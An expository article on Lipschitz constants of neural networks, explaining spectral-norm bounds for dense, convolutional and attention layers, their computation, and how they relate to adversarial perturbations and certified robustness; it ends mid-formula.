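# Lipschitz constants of neural network layers, and how smooth networks are at small scales

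## What a Lipschitz constant is, and what was claimed in 2013

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can stretch the distance between two inputs. If the constant is 3, inputs one unit apart give outputs at most three units apart, and inputs a thousandth apart give outputs at most three thousandths apart. A function is Lipschitz continuous, or simply Lipschitz, if it has a finite Lipschitz constant. The name comes from Rudolf Lipschitz (1832–1903), a professor at Bonn. Brau, Piras and colleagues recount in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on networks with controlled constants, that Lipschitz wanted to know when a differential equation has exactly one solution, and that continuity was too weak a condition to guarantee this.

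A neural network is also a function. An image classifier takes the brightness values of an image's pixels and computes a score for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. The Lipschitz constant limits how much the scores can change when the image is altered slightly. This became a pressing concern in 2013, when researchers found that they could change the answers of well-trained image networks with alterations too small for a person to notice. Such an alteration, found by search, is called an adversarial perturbation. It changes the network's answer even though the correct answer stays the same.

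### Constants, slopes and bounds

Written out, the Lipschitz constant of f is the smallest number L for which

||f(x) − f(y)|| ≤ L ||x − y|| for all inputs x and y.

The double bars stand for Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squares. For example, brightening every pixel in a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit by 0.01 moves the image a distance of 0.28.

A classifier's Lipschitz constant has to refer to its scores, because its label changes abruptly when the input crosses from one class to another. Any classifier that gives more than one answer is therefore discontinuous in its labels, and so cannot be Lipschitz in them. Brau and colleagues make this point explicitly. It also means that a jump in the label is not evidence of a jump in the scores.

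The remaining definitions are easiest to see on a function of one variable. Let g be a ramp that is 0 for x below 0, rises linearly to 1 at x = 0.001, and stays at 1 after that. Its Lipschitz constant is 1000, because it rises by 1 over an interval of length 0.001.

The local Lipschitz constant is the same quantity with x and y restricted to a small neighbourhood of one input. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) defines it over any open set of inputs. The ramp's local constant is 1000 near x = 0.0005 and 0 near x = 0.5, where the ramp is flat. The global constant depends only on where the function is steepest, so a function can be flat almost everywhere and still have a very large one.

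The ramp's steepness depends on the distance over which it is measured. The slope at distance h is ||f(x + hv) − f(x)|| / h, where v is a unit vector. Starting at x = 0 and moving right, the ramp has a slope of 1000 for every h up to 0.001. Beyond that, the slope falls as 1/h, to 100 at h = 0.01 and 1 at h = 1.

In practice nobody can compare all pairs of inputs, so people work with bounds. Any slope found between two inputs is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, but it can be far below the true value. Evaluating the ramp only at 0 and 0.5, for example, gives a slope of 2, while the constant is 1000. Proving an upper bound, a number the constant cannot exceed, requires an argument that covers every pair of inputs. For networks, that argument usually starts from the weights.

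### Layers, ReLU and the operator norm

A network computes its scores in layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, adds a fixed vector b, and then applies a simple function to each entry of the result. The most studied such function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU network is a chain of these layers, normally ending with a linear layer that has no ReLU.

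ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) considers the cases by sign. If both inputs are positive, the ratio of output change to input change is 1, and if both are negative, it is 0. If they lie on opposite sides of zero, the ratio is between 0 and 1. For example, moving the input from −1 to 3, a distance of 4, moves the output from 0 to 3, so the ratio is 3/4. The largest ratio is 1, so ReLU's Lipschitz constant is 1.

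The Lipschitz constant of the matrix step is the largest factor by which W stretches any vector, and b does not affect it because it shifts both outputs equally. This factor is called the operator norm, or spectral norm, of W, and it equals W's largest singular value. A matrix that triples the first coordinate and halves the second has operator norm 3.

When one function feeds into another, their stretching factors multiply at worst. Multiplying the bounds of all the layers gives an upper bound for the whole network, the product bound, which Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) derive in their survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. The ramp shows how this works and where it goes wrong, because the ramp is itself a small ReLU network:

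g(x) = max(0, 1000x) − max(0, 1000x − 1).

The first layer turns x into two numbers that both grow at rate 1000, so its operator norm is 1000√2. The second subtracts one number from the other and has operator norm √2. The product bound is therefore 2000, twice the true constant. This bound is tight only if the first layer's output changes in the direction that the second layer stretches most. Here the first layer makes both numbers rise together, while the second stretches most when one rises and the other falls. In a deep network this mismatch can occur at every layer.

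### Why every ReLU network has a finite constant

A ReLU network with finite weights is Lipschitz because its product bound, a product of finitely many finite numbers, is finite. A more geometric argument shows what the network looks like at small scales.

Each ReLU is either on, passing its input through unchanged, or off, giving zero. Once we fix which ReLUs are on, the whole network computes an affine function, f(x) = Ax + b, which is a matrix multiplication followed by a shift. When the input moves far enough to turn some ReLUs on or off, A and b change. A network with n neurons has at most 2^n on/off patterns, so it has finitely many affine pieces, and these meet at their borders because ReLU is continuous. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (Arora, Basu and colleagues, 2016) proved the converse, that every continuous function made of finitely many affine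 pieces can be computed by some ReLU network. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) proves the same equivalence with a different construction.

A straight line from x to y passes through finitely many pieces. Inside each piece, the output moves by at most the operator norm of that piece's matrix A times the length of the line inside the piece. Crossing a border adds nothing. In total, the output moves by at most the largest of these operator norms times ||x − y||, and the largest norm is finite because there are finitely many pieces. Jordan and Dimakis generalized this by proving that the local constant of any Lipschitz function equals the largest norm among the function's matrices of derivatives in the region, given a suitable convention for the kinks.

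A ReLU network is therefore exactly linear at scales smaller than a piece. To measure how small the pieces are, Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, trained fully connected networks on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, and computed the distance from 10,000 sample points to the nearest border between pieces. Throughout training, the average distance stayed roughly between 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of neurons. For a network of 192 neurons, that is between about 0.002 and 0.008. They suggest, as a rule of thumb, that two inputs closer together than this probably share a piece and so are unlikely to get different answers. The first claim is sound, but the second also requires the piece to be fairly flat, and linear pieces can be steep. For example, the ramp is linear over its first thousandth, but a classifier that answers "yes"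 whenever g exceeds 0.5 changes its answer in the middle of that piece.

The square root function has no finite Lipschitz constant near 0, and its graph looks steeper the more we magnify it there. The function is continuous at 0, but its slope from 0 to h is √h / h = 1/√h, which grows without limit as h shrinks. The table compares the two functions, both measured from x = 0.

| Distance h | Slope of the ramp | Slope of the square root |
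|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 1000 | 100 |
| 0.000001 | 1000 | 1000 |
| 0.00000001 | 1000 | 10,000 |

At every distance in the table between 1 and a millionth, the ramp is steeper than the square root, even though the ramp has a Lipschitz constant and the square root does not. If the inputs that matter differ by a hundredth or a thousandth, the existence of a finite constant does not guarantee that their outputs will be close.

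### The claim of December 2013

In a paper of December 2013, Szegedy and co-authors took images that deep networks classified correctly and found small changes that made the networks misclassify them, though the altered images looked the same as the originals. They concluded that the smoothness assumption, that inputs close to each other get similar outputs, does not hold for deep networks. Many kernel methods, which predict the answer for a new input by comparing it with training examples, rely on this assumption. Szegedy and co-authors described the mappings that deep networks learn as "fairly discontinuous". They also computed an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of each layer of a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and several of these bounds were well above 1.

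"Fairly discontinuous" is an odd phrase if taken literally, since a function is either continuous or not, and the scores of a ReLU network are continuous. The 2013 paper, which people cite for the idea that deep networks are not smooth, is also an early source for the proof that they are Lipschitz. A later survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2018), credits Szegedy and co-authors with showing that ReLU layers and two other common kinds of layer are Lipschitz continuous.

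A large upper bound allows a function to be steep but doesn't show that it is. The ramp is a small example, since its product bound is too large by a factor of two. Brau and colleagues therefore go too far when they read the large layer bounds as an explanation of why two nearly identical images can get very different scores. The evidence for steepness in 2013 came from the perturbations.

Kernel methods can also be brittle under small changes to their inputs. In the same period, Biggio and co-authors, working on computer security, showed that an attacker could evade support vector machines, the best-known kernel method, as well as neural networks.

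### Three meanings of "not Lipschitz at small scales"

People who say that deep networks are "not Lipschitz", or not Lipschitz at small scales, can mean different things, and evidence for one claim often doesn't support another.

They may mean that no finite constant exists. This is a statement about formulas that only a proof can settle, because every measured slope is finite. The statement is false for ReLU networks but true of some other components, including the standard attention layer of language models when its inputs may be arbitrarily large. Luo and colleagues note that attention has a finite constant on any bounded region.

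They may mean that the constant is finite but very large. The relevant evidence is then slopes found on trained networks, since one steep slope proves that the constant is at least that large. An upper bound can only prove that a constant is small. Closing the gap between lower and upper bounds is hard in general. Computing the exact Euclidean constant of a ReLU network is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known or expected. Jordan and Dimakis showed that, under a standard assumption about computation, no efficient algorithm can even approximate the constant reasonably well for two other common ways of measuring distance. Their exact method for those distances can take exponential time, and they did not expect it to scale to large image classifiers. Studies of bigger networks therefore report lower and upper bounds. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*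 (Khromov and Singh, 2023) tracks both across architectures and datasets.

However, a large Lipschitz constant alone is weak evidence of how a network behaves. Multiplying the weights and biases of a classifier's last layer by 100 raises the Lipschitz constant a hundredfold but doesn't change the class predicted for any input.

The third meaning, and the usual one, takes care of this: over short distances the slope is too steep for the task. "Too steep" needs a yardstick, and the yardstick is the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. For a rival class to catch up, the cheapest route is for the correct score to fall by half the margin and the rival to rise by half, which moves the list of scores by the margin divided by √2. With Lipschitz constant L, the input must then move by at least

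margin / (√2 · L).

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved this guarantee in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, and it still holds if L is replaced by any upper bound on L. It gives a certified radius, a distance within which no change to the input can alter the answer. With a margin of 4 and a constant of 10, the radius is 0.28, which is the size of the change made by brightening all 784 pixels by 0.01. With a constant of 1000, the radius is 0.0028. Multiplying the last layer by 100 doesn't change the radius, because it multiplies both the margin and the constant by 100.

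Conversely, if a perturbation of length h overturns a margin M, the slope along it is at least M / (√2 · h). Every adversarial perturbation therefore provides a measurement of the slope and direct evidence for the third meaning. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) also uses "non-Lipschitz" in this sense, for networks where a small change to the input can move the internal representation a long way, whether or not a finite constant exists.

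Tsuzuku and colleagues compared these quantities on a small image classifier trained in the ordinary way. Their upper bound on the Lipschitz constant was about 40 times the largest slope they found anywhere, which was only 1.13 times the largest slope found near individual images. The smallest adversarial perturbation found by a search was 1.82 times as long as the local slopes would suggest. The local slopes therefore predicted the size of this perturbation to within a factor of two, while the bound computed from the weights was off by far more. These figures are estimates, and the search for slopes may have missed the steepest ones, so the true gap below the upper bound could be smaller than a factor of 40.

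## Upper bounds computed from the weights of one layer

Smoothness is easiest to prove for a single layer, because most of a layer is a matrix. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) computed an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of each of the eight layers of AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. The bound can be proved in one line, but computing it takes more work, especially for the convolutional layers that do most of the processing in an image network.

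### From the weights to a bound

Take the layer f(x) = max(0, Wx + b) and any two inputs x and y. Then

||f(x) − f(y)|| ≤ ||(Wx + b) − (Wy + b)|| = ||W(x − y)|| ≤ ||W|| · ||x − y||.

The first step holds because ReLU, applied to each entry, has Lipschitz constant 1, the second because b cancels, and the last by the definition of the operator norm. The layer's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most ||W||.

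The Lipschitz constant of a ReLU layer can be smaller than the upper bound given by the norm of its weight matrix W. Suppose W sends a single number x to the pair (x, −x), and the bias b is 0. The norm of W is √2, but only one of the two outputs can be positive at a time, so the layer's constant after the ReLU is 1. If b instead adds 1 to both outputs, both neurons are on whenever x lies between −1 and 1, and the constant rises to √2. The bias can therefore change how tight the bound is, even though the bound depends only on W.

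Other activation functions change the first step by a fixed factor. Luo and colleagues prove that the sigmoid, an S-shaped function common in older networks, has a constant of 1/4, and that the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, has a constant of 1/2. Earlier papers had listed 1 for each. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018), for example, gives 1 for the sigmoid. A bound that uses 1 is still valid, but it is four times larger than necessary for every sigmoid layer. For the GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many transformers use, a constant of 1 is too small. Its slope reaches about 1.13 near x = 1.4, so a GELU layer needs the bound 1.13 · ||W||.

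Many image networks also contain max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small window of the image. The largest value in a window cannot change by more than the biggest single change inside the window, which is at most the Euclidean length of all the changes inside it. If the windows do not overlap, each pixel belongs to only one window. Adding up the squares over all windows, we find that the output moves no further than the input, so the layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

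Szegedy and colleagues call max-pooling contractive without requiring separate windows, but AlexNet's max-pooling layers have overlapping windows and a Lipschitz constant of 2. The windows are three pixels wide and move two pixels at a time, so some pixels lie in four windows at once. Brightening one such pixel by 1 in a black image changes four outputs by 1 each, which is a distance of 2. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) bounds the constant for overlapping windows by the number of windows sharing a pixel, here 4. This bound is valid but loose, since adding up squares as above gives the square root of that number as a bound.

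### Finding the largest singular value

For a matrix of moderate size, standard software computes all the singular values directly. For larger ones the usual tool is the power method:

1. Start with a random vector v of length 1.
2. Compute WᵀWv, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged.
3. Rescale the result to length 1 and call it v again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then report ||Wv||.

Power iteration works because multiplying a vector v by WᵀW scales its component along each singular direction by the square of the corresponding singular value. The component along the direction with the largest singular value therefore grows relative to the others in every round. For example, if W triples the first coordinate and halves the second, and v starts with two equal coordinates, the first estimate of the norm is 2.15. One round multiplies the first coordinate by 9 and the second by 1/4,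 which brings the estimate to 2.999, close to the true norm of 3. The estimate converges much more slowly when the two largest singular values are close together.

The estimate approaches the spectral norm of W from below, because ||Wv|| measures how much W stretches one unit vector v. Stopping the power method early therefore gives a lower bound on the spectral norm, when an upper bound is needed. In tests on random matrices with 2000 rows and 1000 columns, Delattre and colleagues found that the power method's estimate was 3.3% too low on average after 10 rounds and 0.14% too low after 100.

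Their alternative, Gram iteration, approaches the norm from above. It works because the norm of WᵀW is the square of the norm of W, and the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries is never smaller than its norm. For the matrix above, that square root is 3.04. Replacing W by WᵀW gives 9.0035, and the square root of that is 3.0006. Each further replacement squares the singular values again, so the largest soon dominates the sum. On the random matrices, ten steps took under 2 milliseconds and overestimated the norm by less than a thousandth of a percent. However, Gram iteration must store the matrix and multiply it by its transpose, whereas the power method only needs to apply the matrix to vectors.

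Scaman and Virmaux use this last property to avoid writing down the matrix at all. For a layer f(x) = Wx + b without its ReLU, they define

g(x) = ½ ||f(x) − f(0)||².

Subtracting f(0) removes b, so g(x) = ½ ||Wx||², and the gradient of g at x is WᵀWx. Deep-learning software computes gradients automatically, so a program can run the layer forward on v, take the gradient of g, rescale it, and repeat. The same few lines of code work for a dense layer or a convolution with any padding and stride, because they apply the layer just as the network does.

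### Why the norm of a convolution is a maximum over frequencies

A convolutional layer slides a small array of weights, the kernel, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. This is equivalent to multiplying by a very large matrix with many repeated entries. A typical early layer in ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, takes in 64 channels (stacked images of features) of 56 × 56 pixels and produces another 64 of the same size. Its kernel has 36,864 weights, and its matrix has about 40 billion entries.

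As a shortcut, some widely used training methods flatten the kernel into a small matrix, with one row per output channel, and take the norm of that matrix. This can differ from the norm of the whole layer, because the matrix describes what happens to only one patch of the image. Neighbouring patches share pixels, so a change to one pixel reaches several outputs.

The one-dimensional kernel (1, 1, −1) shows the error. At each position, it adds the entry there to the next one and subtracts the one after that. Flattened, the kernel is a vector of length √3, about 1.73. But the layer maps the repeating input 1, 1, −1, −1 to the repeating output 3, 1, −3, −1. The sum of squares over one period rises from 4 to 20, so the layer stretches this input by a factor of √5, about 2.24.

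To see that nothing stretches further, consider how the layer treats a wave. Sliding a kernel along a wave gives back the same wave, only taller or shorter and shifted. For a wave that turns by an angle φ at each step, the kernel multiplies it by

1 + e^(iφ) − e^(2iφ).

Dividing by e^(iφ), which has length 1, leaves 1 − 2i sin φ, so the gain at this frequency is √(1 + 4 sin²φ). Every input is a sum of waves of different frequencies, which are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add. The layer multiplies each squared length by at most the largest squared gain, so no input is stretched more than the single wave with the largest gain. The norm is therefore the maximum gain over all frequencies, which is √5, at φ = 90°, where the wave repeats every four steps.

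The maximum must be taken over enough frequencies. A three-point Fourier grid, the natural choice for a kernel with three entries, includes only 0°, 120° and 240°. The gains there are 1, 2 and 2, so the maximum over the grid is 2, which is below the true peak.

With several channels, each frequency has a small matrix instead of a single gain, with one row per output channel and one column per input channel. The norm of the layer is the largest norm among these matrices. This is because changing to the basis of waves preserves lengths and splits the layer's matrix into separate blocks, one per frequency, as *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors* (2026) notes.

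Flattening can underestimate the norm by more than it does here. For a 3 × 3 kernel of nine equal weights, acting on one channel, the true norm on a large image is three times the flattened one. *Fantastic Four* (2019), which gives four bounds on the norm, cites earlier observations of the same underestimation. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) still proposes the kernel's own norm as an approximation for the layer's. Its argument correctly leads to the maximum of the kernel's Fourier transform when the image is much larger than the kernel, but that maximum can differ from the kernel's norm (2.24 versus 1.73 in the earlier example).

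### What stride changes

A layer with stride 2 moves its kernel two pixels at a time, so it computes only every second output in each direction. Its matrix is the stride-1 matrix with some rows deleted. Deleting entries from the output vector cannot increase its length, so deleting these rows cannot increase the matrix's norm.

A larger stride need not lower the norm. For the kernel (1, 1, −1), the norm is still √5 at stride 2, because two waves whose frequencies differ by half a turn per position become indistinguishable at the positions that remain, so their outputs can add. At stride 3 the patches no longer share any entries, so the layer's norm drops to that of the flattened kernel, √3.

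Stride makes groups of frequencies fold onto each other. For one channel in one dimension, the norm is the largest root mean square of the gains within any group. For images with several channels, one joins the matrices of all the frequencies in a group side by side, takes the norm of the result, and divides by the stride. On a large image, a stride of s can reduce the norm by at most a factor of s, because the outputs at stride 1 are the outputs of s² shifted copies of the layer at stride s.

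In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues gave a formula for strided convolutions that joins the folded frequencies in this way. An early version omits the division by the stride. The division is needed because a layer that only drops pixels has norm 1, but the formula without it gives 4 at stride 4.

Later papers often resorted to the power method for strides above 1. *Existence, Stability and Scalability of Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) uses it to compute the largest and smallest singular values, and describes computing all of them as impractical. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) cites a later extension of the Fourier method to strided layers.

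### Padding, cost and tightness

At the edge of an image, the kernel extends past the pixels, so the layer has to fill in the missing values. Most networks use zeros. The Fourier calculation is exact for circular padding, where the image wraps around so that its left edge follows its right edge, but this padding is rare in practice. For the kernel (1, 1, −1), centred on each entry, the norms are as follows.

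| Length of input | Circular padding | Zero padding |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.000 | 1.732 |
| 10 | 2.149 | 2.164 |
| 100 | 2.236 | 2.235 |

The norms in both columns approach √5 as the input grows. At length 10 the zero-padded layer has the larger norm, so the exact norm for circular padding is not always an upper bound when the network uses zero padding. The maximum over all angles, not only those on the grid, is an upper bound for both norms, because a zero-padded layer is an infinitely long convolution with parts cut off.

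Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, gave the first practical exact method for the multi-channel layers in common use. The method takes two lines of NumPy code. It computes the Fourier transform of the kernel on a grid as large as the image, then finds the singular values of the small matrix at each frequency. For c channels in and out and an image n pixels wide, *LFA applied to CNNs* (2025) counts c² Fourier transforms and n² singular value decompositions, which is 4096 and 3136 for the ResNet18 layer described above. That paper uses a technique from numerical analysis to compute the full list of singular values faster. If only the largest is needed, running Gram iteration on the small matrices is much faster.

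Delattre and colleagues compared five methods on a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, using one graphics card. The methods were their own, that of Sedghi and colleagues, *Fantastic Four*, the power method as adapted to convolutions by Ryu and colleagues (run for 100 rounds), and a closed formula by Araujo and colleagues. The table gives the results for the first 3 × 3 layer (64 channels) and the last (512 channels).

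| Method | Padding assumed | First 3 × 3 layer | Seconds | Last 3 × 3 layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All singular values (Sedghi and colleagues) | circular | 6.00 | 7.47 | 7.48 |
| Gram iteration (Delattre and colleagues) | circular | 6.00 | 0.0014 | 7.48 |
| Power method (Ryu and co-authors) | zero | 6.00 | 1.07 | 7.43 |
| Smallest of four bounds (*Fantastic Four*) | circular | 9.32 | 0.026 | 7.60 |
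| Closed formula (Araujo and co-authors) | zero | 17.59 | 0.0003 | 57.33 |

Gram iteration matches the exact method's result in about one five-thousandth of the time. The closed formula is even faster and holds for zero padding, but its bound for the last layer is more than seven times too large. This matters because the bound for a whole network is the product of its layers' bounds.

*Fantastic Four* reshapes the kernel into a matrix in four ways and takes the smallest of the resulting bounds. It reports bounds within 1.5 times the exact norm in every layer but the first. In the comparison on ResNet18, the bound exceeded the exact norm by 82% in the first layer and by at most 55% in the others. In one layer the computed bound was 2.03, below the exact norm of 2.05, because the power method used to compute it had not converged.

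Delattre and colleagues state that their values always lie above the zero-padding reference, but their table contains an exception. For one layer with 128 channels, Gram iteration gives 4.39 and the power method gives 4.41. Since the power method can only underestimate, the zero-padded norm must be at least 4.41, apart from rounding. The discrepancy is small, and the two paddings agree to within 1% across all 20 convolutions, but even a slight underestimate cannot serve as an upper bound in a proof. In their tests on random kernels, the gap between paddings grew with kernel size and shrank with image size. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* warns that circular approximations can have large errors, and one would expect these errors with small images and wide kernels.

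Several methods deal with zero padding directly. *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020) adjusts the circular singular values to approximate the zero-padded ones. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen, 2024) extends Gram iteration to give a guaranteed upper bound, convolving the kernel with itself instead of multiplying huge matrices. For the kernel (1, 1, −1), one step gives (−1, 0, 3, 0, −1). The absolute values of these entries add up to 5, so √5 is an upper bound for every input length, and no smaller bound holds for all lengths.

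*Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba, 2024) gives a bound that does not depend on the image size. It treats the kernel as an array with four axes: output channel, input channel, height and width. The kernel's tensor norm is the largest value obtainable by taking a weighted sum along every axis, where each axis's weights form a vector of length 1. For a kernel of h by w pixels, the layer's norm is at most √(hw) times the tensor norm. *Tensorion* (2026), which uses this result in a training algorithm, restates it for stride 1 and either zero or circular padding. It also gives a lower bound: on a large enough image, the layer's norm is at least the tensor norm. The upper bound for a 3 × 3 kernel is therefore at most three times too large on such an image. In one dimension, the two bounds place the norm for the kernel (1, 1,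 −1) between 1.73 and 3.

### The AlexNet numbers

AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three dense ones, in which every output depends on every input. The table gives the bounds from the final version and an early version of Szegedy and colleagues' paper. The last column comes from *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zou, Balan and Singh, 2018), which applies the same Fourier method, with stride, to a different trained copy of AlexNet, distributed with the software library MatConvNet. That column covers only the convolutional layers.

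| Layer | Kernel or matrix | Final version | Early version | MatConvNet copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 11 × 11, 3 to 96 channels | 2.75 | 20 | 0.26 |
| Convolution 2 | 5 × 5, 96 to 256 channels | 10 | 10 | 6.78 |
| Convolution 3 | 3 × 3, 256 to 384 channels | 7 | 7 | 6.54 |
| Convolution 4 | 3 × 3, 384 to 384 channels | 7.5 | 7.3 | 13.39 |
| Convolution 5 | 3 × 3, 384 to 256 channels | 11 | 11 | 16.09 |
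| Dense 1 | 9216 to 4096 | 3.12 | 3.12 | – |
| Dense 2 | 4096 to 4096 | 4 | 4 | – |
| Dense 3 | 4096 to 1000 | 4 | 4 | – |

The first two versions of the paper gave an upper bound of 20 for the first layer. The final version gives 2.75, about a seventh of that, but keeps the comment on the table that "instabilities can appear as soon as in the first convolutional layer".

The first layer's stride of 4 can lower the norm at most fourfold, from 20 to 5, so stride alone cannot explain the revision. Restoring the missing division in the early formula would also give 5. Something else must have changed too, such as the weights, the pixel scale or another detail of the calculation.

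The first layer's norm depends on the scale of the pixels. If we multiply all pixel values by 255 and divide the first layer's weights by 255, the network gives the same outputs, but its first-layer norm is 255 times smaller. MatConvNet's copy takes pixels on a scale from 0 to 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, its first-layer norm of 0.26 would become 67. First-layer norms are therefore comparable only between networks whose inputs are in the same units. The norms of later layers do not depend on the pixel scale, but they still differ between the two copies by up to a factor of 1.8. Scaman and Virmaux likewise attribute the difference between their AlexNet result and the 2013 result to different weights.

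These norms, between 3 and 11, are all above 1, so none of these layers is guaranteed not to expand its input. But a matrix can have such a norm without any training. Delattre and colleagues computed norms of square matrices filled with random numbers of variance 1, and found 62.95 for 1000 rows and 199.77 for 10,000, close to twice the square root of the number of rows. ReLU networks today commonly start from random weights with variance 2/p, where p is the number of inputs to a neuron. At that scale a square matrix has a norm of about 2.83, which is how much it stretches a vector in the worst direction. It stretches a typical vector by only √2, half as much, and the ReLU then removes about half of the squared length, so the signal keeps its size. AlexNet's middle dense layer has a norm of 4, only 1.4 times that of such a random matrix.

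### Later image networks and transformers

The layers of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network from 2014, have norms in the same range. Zou and colleagues again used trained weights from MatConvNet and the Fourier method with stride. The first convolution has norm 5.86. Most of the network consists of nine modules in which several convolutions run side by side, and Zou and colleagues treated each module as two layers. The first layer, which reduces the number of channels, has a norm between 2.2 and 3.8, depending on the module. The second, which does the main convolutions, has a norm between 5.1 and 7.6.

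In ResNet18, Gram iteration gives 15.91 for the first layer, a 7 × 7 convolution. The sixteen 3 × 3 convolutions range from 3.82 to 17.60, and the second-to-last has the largest value. Three 1 × 1 convolutions, which only mix channels at each pixel, have much smaller norms of 1.91, 1.21 and 2.05. Delattre and colleagues do not state the stride, but the close agreement between the methods suggests that they used stride 1 throughout. ResNet18's first layer has a stride of 2, so its norm could be as low as about 8. The values also leave out batch normalisation, which follows each convolution and rescales its channels, so they don't describe the network's complete blocks.

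The same tools work for most of the weights in transformers, the networks behind language models and many recent image models. A transformer's dense layers are ordinary matrices, so Gram iteration or the power method applies directly. An image transformer usually begins by cutting the picture into non-overlapping square patches and multiplying each by the same matrix. This is a convolution whose stride equals the width of its kernel, the only case in which the flattened kernel gives the exact norm. The tools do not work for attention layers, which multiply together quantities computed from the input.

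## Layers that have no finite Lipschitz constant

An attention layer takes in a list of vectors, called tokens, which represent word fragments or image patches. It replaces each token with a weighted average over the whole list. For token x_i, the layer computes a score for every token x_j, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and averages:

- score_ij = x_iᵀ A x_j
- (P_i1, …, P_in) = softmax(score_i1, …, score_in)
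- output_i = Σ_j P_ij V x_j

Training fixes the matrices A and V, but the attention weights also depend on the tokens. The layer's slope can therefore grow as the square of the tokens' size, which the formula does not limit.

### The constant of softmax

Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides the results by their sum. Its Lipschitz constant is only 1/2, so it is not what makes attention steep. If s_i is the i-th weight, raising score i changes s_i at the rate s_i(1 − s_i), and raising another score j changes it at the rate −s_i s_j. These rates form a symmetric matrix, whose norm is at most its largest absolute row sum. The absolute values in row i add up to 2s_i(1 − s_i), which is at most 1/2.

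Nair (2025) proved in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2 for every p-norm, the family of length measures that includes Euclidean length. The slope is steepest when two equal scores are far above all the others. With two scores of 0 and eight of −20, Nair found a slope of 0.49999995. Nine earlier papers on Nair's list assume a constant of 1, and a tenth reports 1/4, which is too small to be an upper bound.

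### Why dot-product attention has no finite constant

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that standard attention is not Lipschitz if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. The proof is easiest to follow when each token is a single number, V is 1, and A is a number, a.

Suppose x_i moves and the other tokens stay where they are. The output moves partly because x_i is itself in the average, with weight P_ii. It also moves because the scores change. The score for token x_j changes at the rate a·x_j, which shifts weight between the tokens, and the average responds at the rate a times the variance of the tokens under the current weights. A third term appears because x_i occurs twice in its own score, but it vanishes at x_i = 0. At that point all the scores are 0 and all the weights are 1/n, so

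derivative of output_i with respect to x_i = a · (variance of the tokens) + 1/n.

The other tokens can be as spread out as we like, so this derivative has no upper limit. Kim and colleagues extend the argument to vectors, layers with several attention heads, and every p-norm. The derivative is still unbounded if the layer has bias terms.

For example, if a = 1 and the three tokens are 0, s and −s, the variance is 2s²/3, so the derivative is (2s² + 1)/3. The first output starts at 0 and approaches s as the first token increases.

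| Size s of the other tokens | Derivative at 0 | Move of the first token that brings its output to s/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67 | 0.083 |
| 100 | 6,667 | 0.0083 |
| 1000 | 666,667 | 0.00083 |

The derivative is finite in every row, and attention has a finite local Lipschitz constant at every input. We can make the slope exceed any limit only by letting the inputs grow. When the tokens are large, the output changes steeply over very short distances, covering half its range while the first token moves by less than 1/s.

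### Bounds when the inputs are bounded

Transformers normally rescale their tokens before attention. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, point out that this limits each token's length to a radius R, which depends only on the parameters of the normalisation layer. With the default parameters, R is the square root of the number of entries in a token, or 27.7 for the 768 entries used in BERT and GPT-2, two early language models.

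Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on such a bounded set. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that the restriction matters little in practice, because a transformer has only finitely many possible inputs. Kim and colleagues had already raised the main objection to relying on a bounded set, that the constant may be too large to be useful.

Castin and colleagues proved that for n tokens of length at most R, the constant is at most

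√3 · ||V|| · √( ||A||² R⁴ (4n + 1) + n ).

They proved a slightly smaller bound for masked attention, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, as in models that generate text. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, improved the bound for unmasked attention to

||V|| · √n · (1 + 2 ||A|| R²).

On long sequences this is smaller by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.7. Both bounds grow like R² and √n. The three-token example explains the R². The √n arises when every token attends to the same one. Moving that token then moves each of the n outputs by the same distance, so the output as a whole moves √n times as far.

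Yudin and colleagues also derived a bound for one particular input, which uses the attention weights there:

||V|| · ( ||P|| + 2 ||X||² ||A|| · max_i ||M_i|| ).

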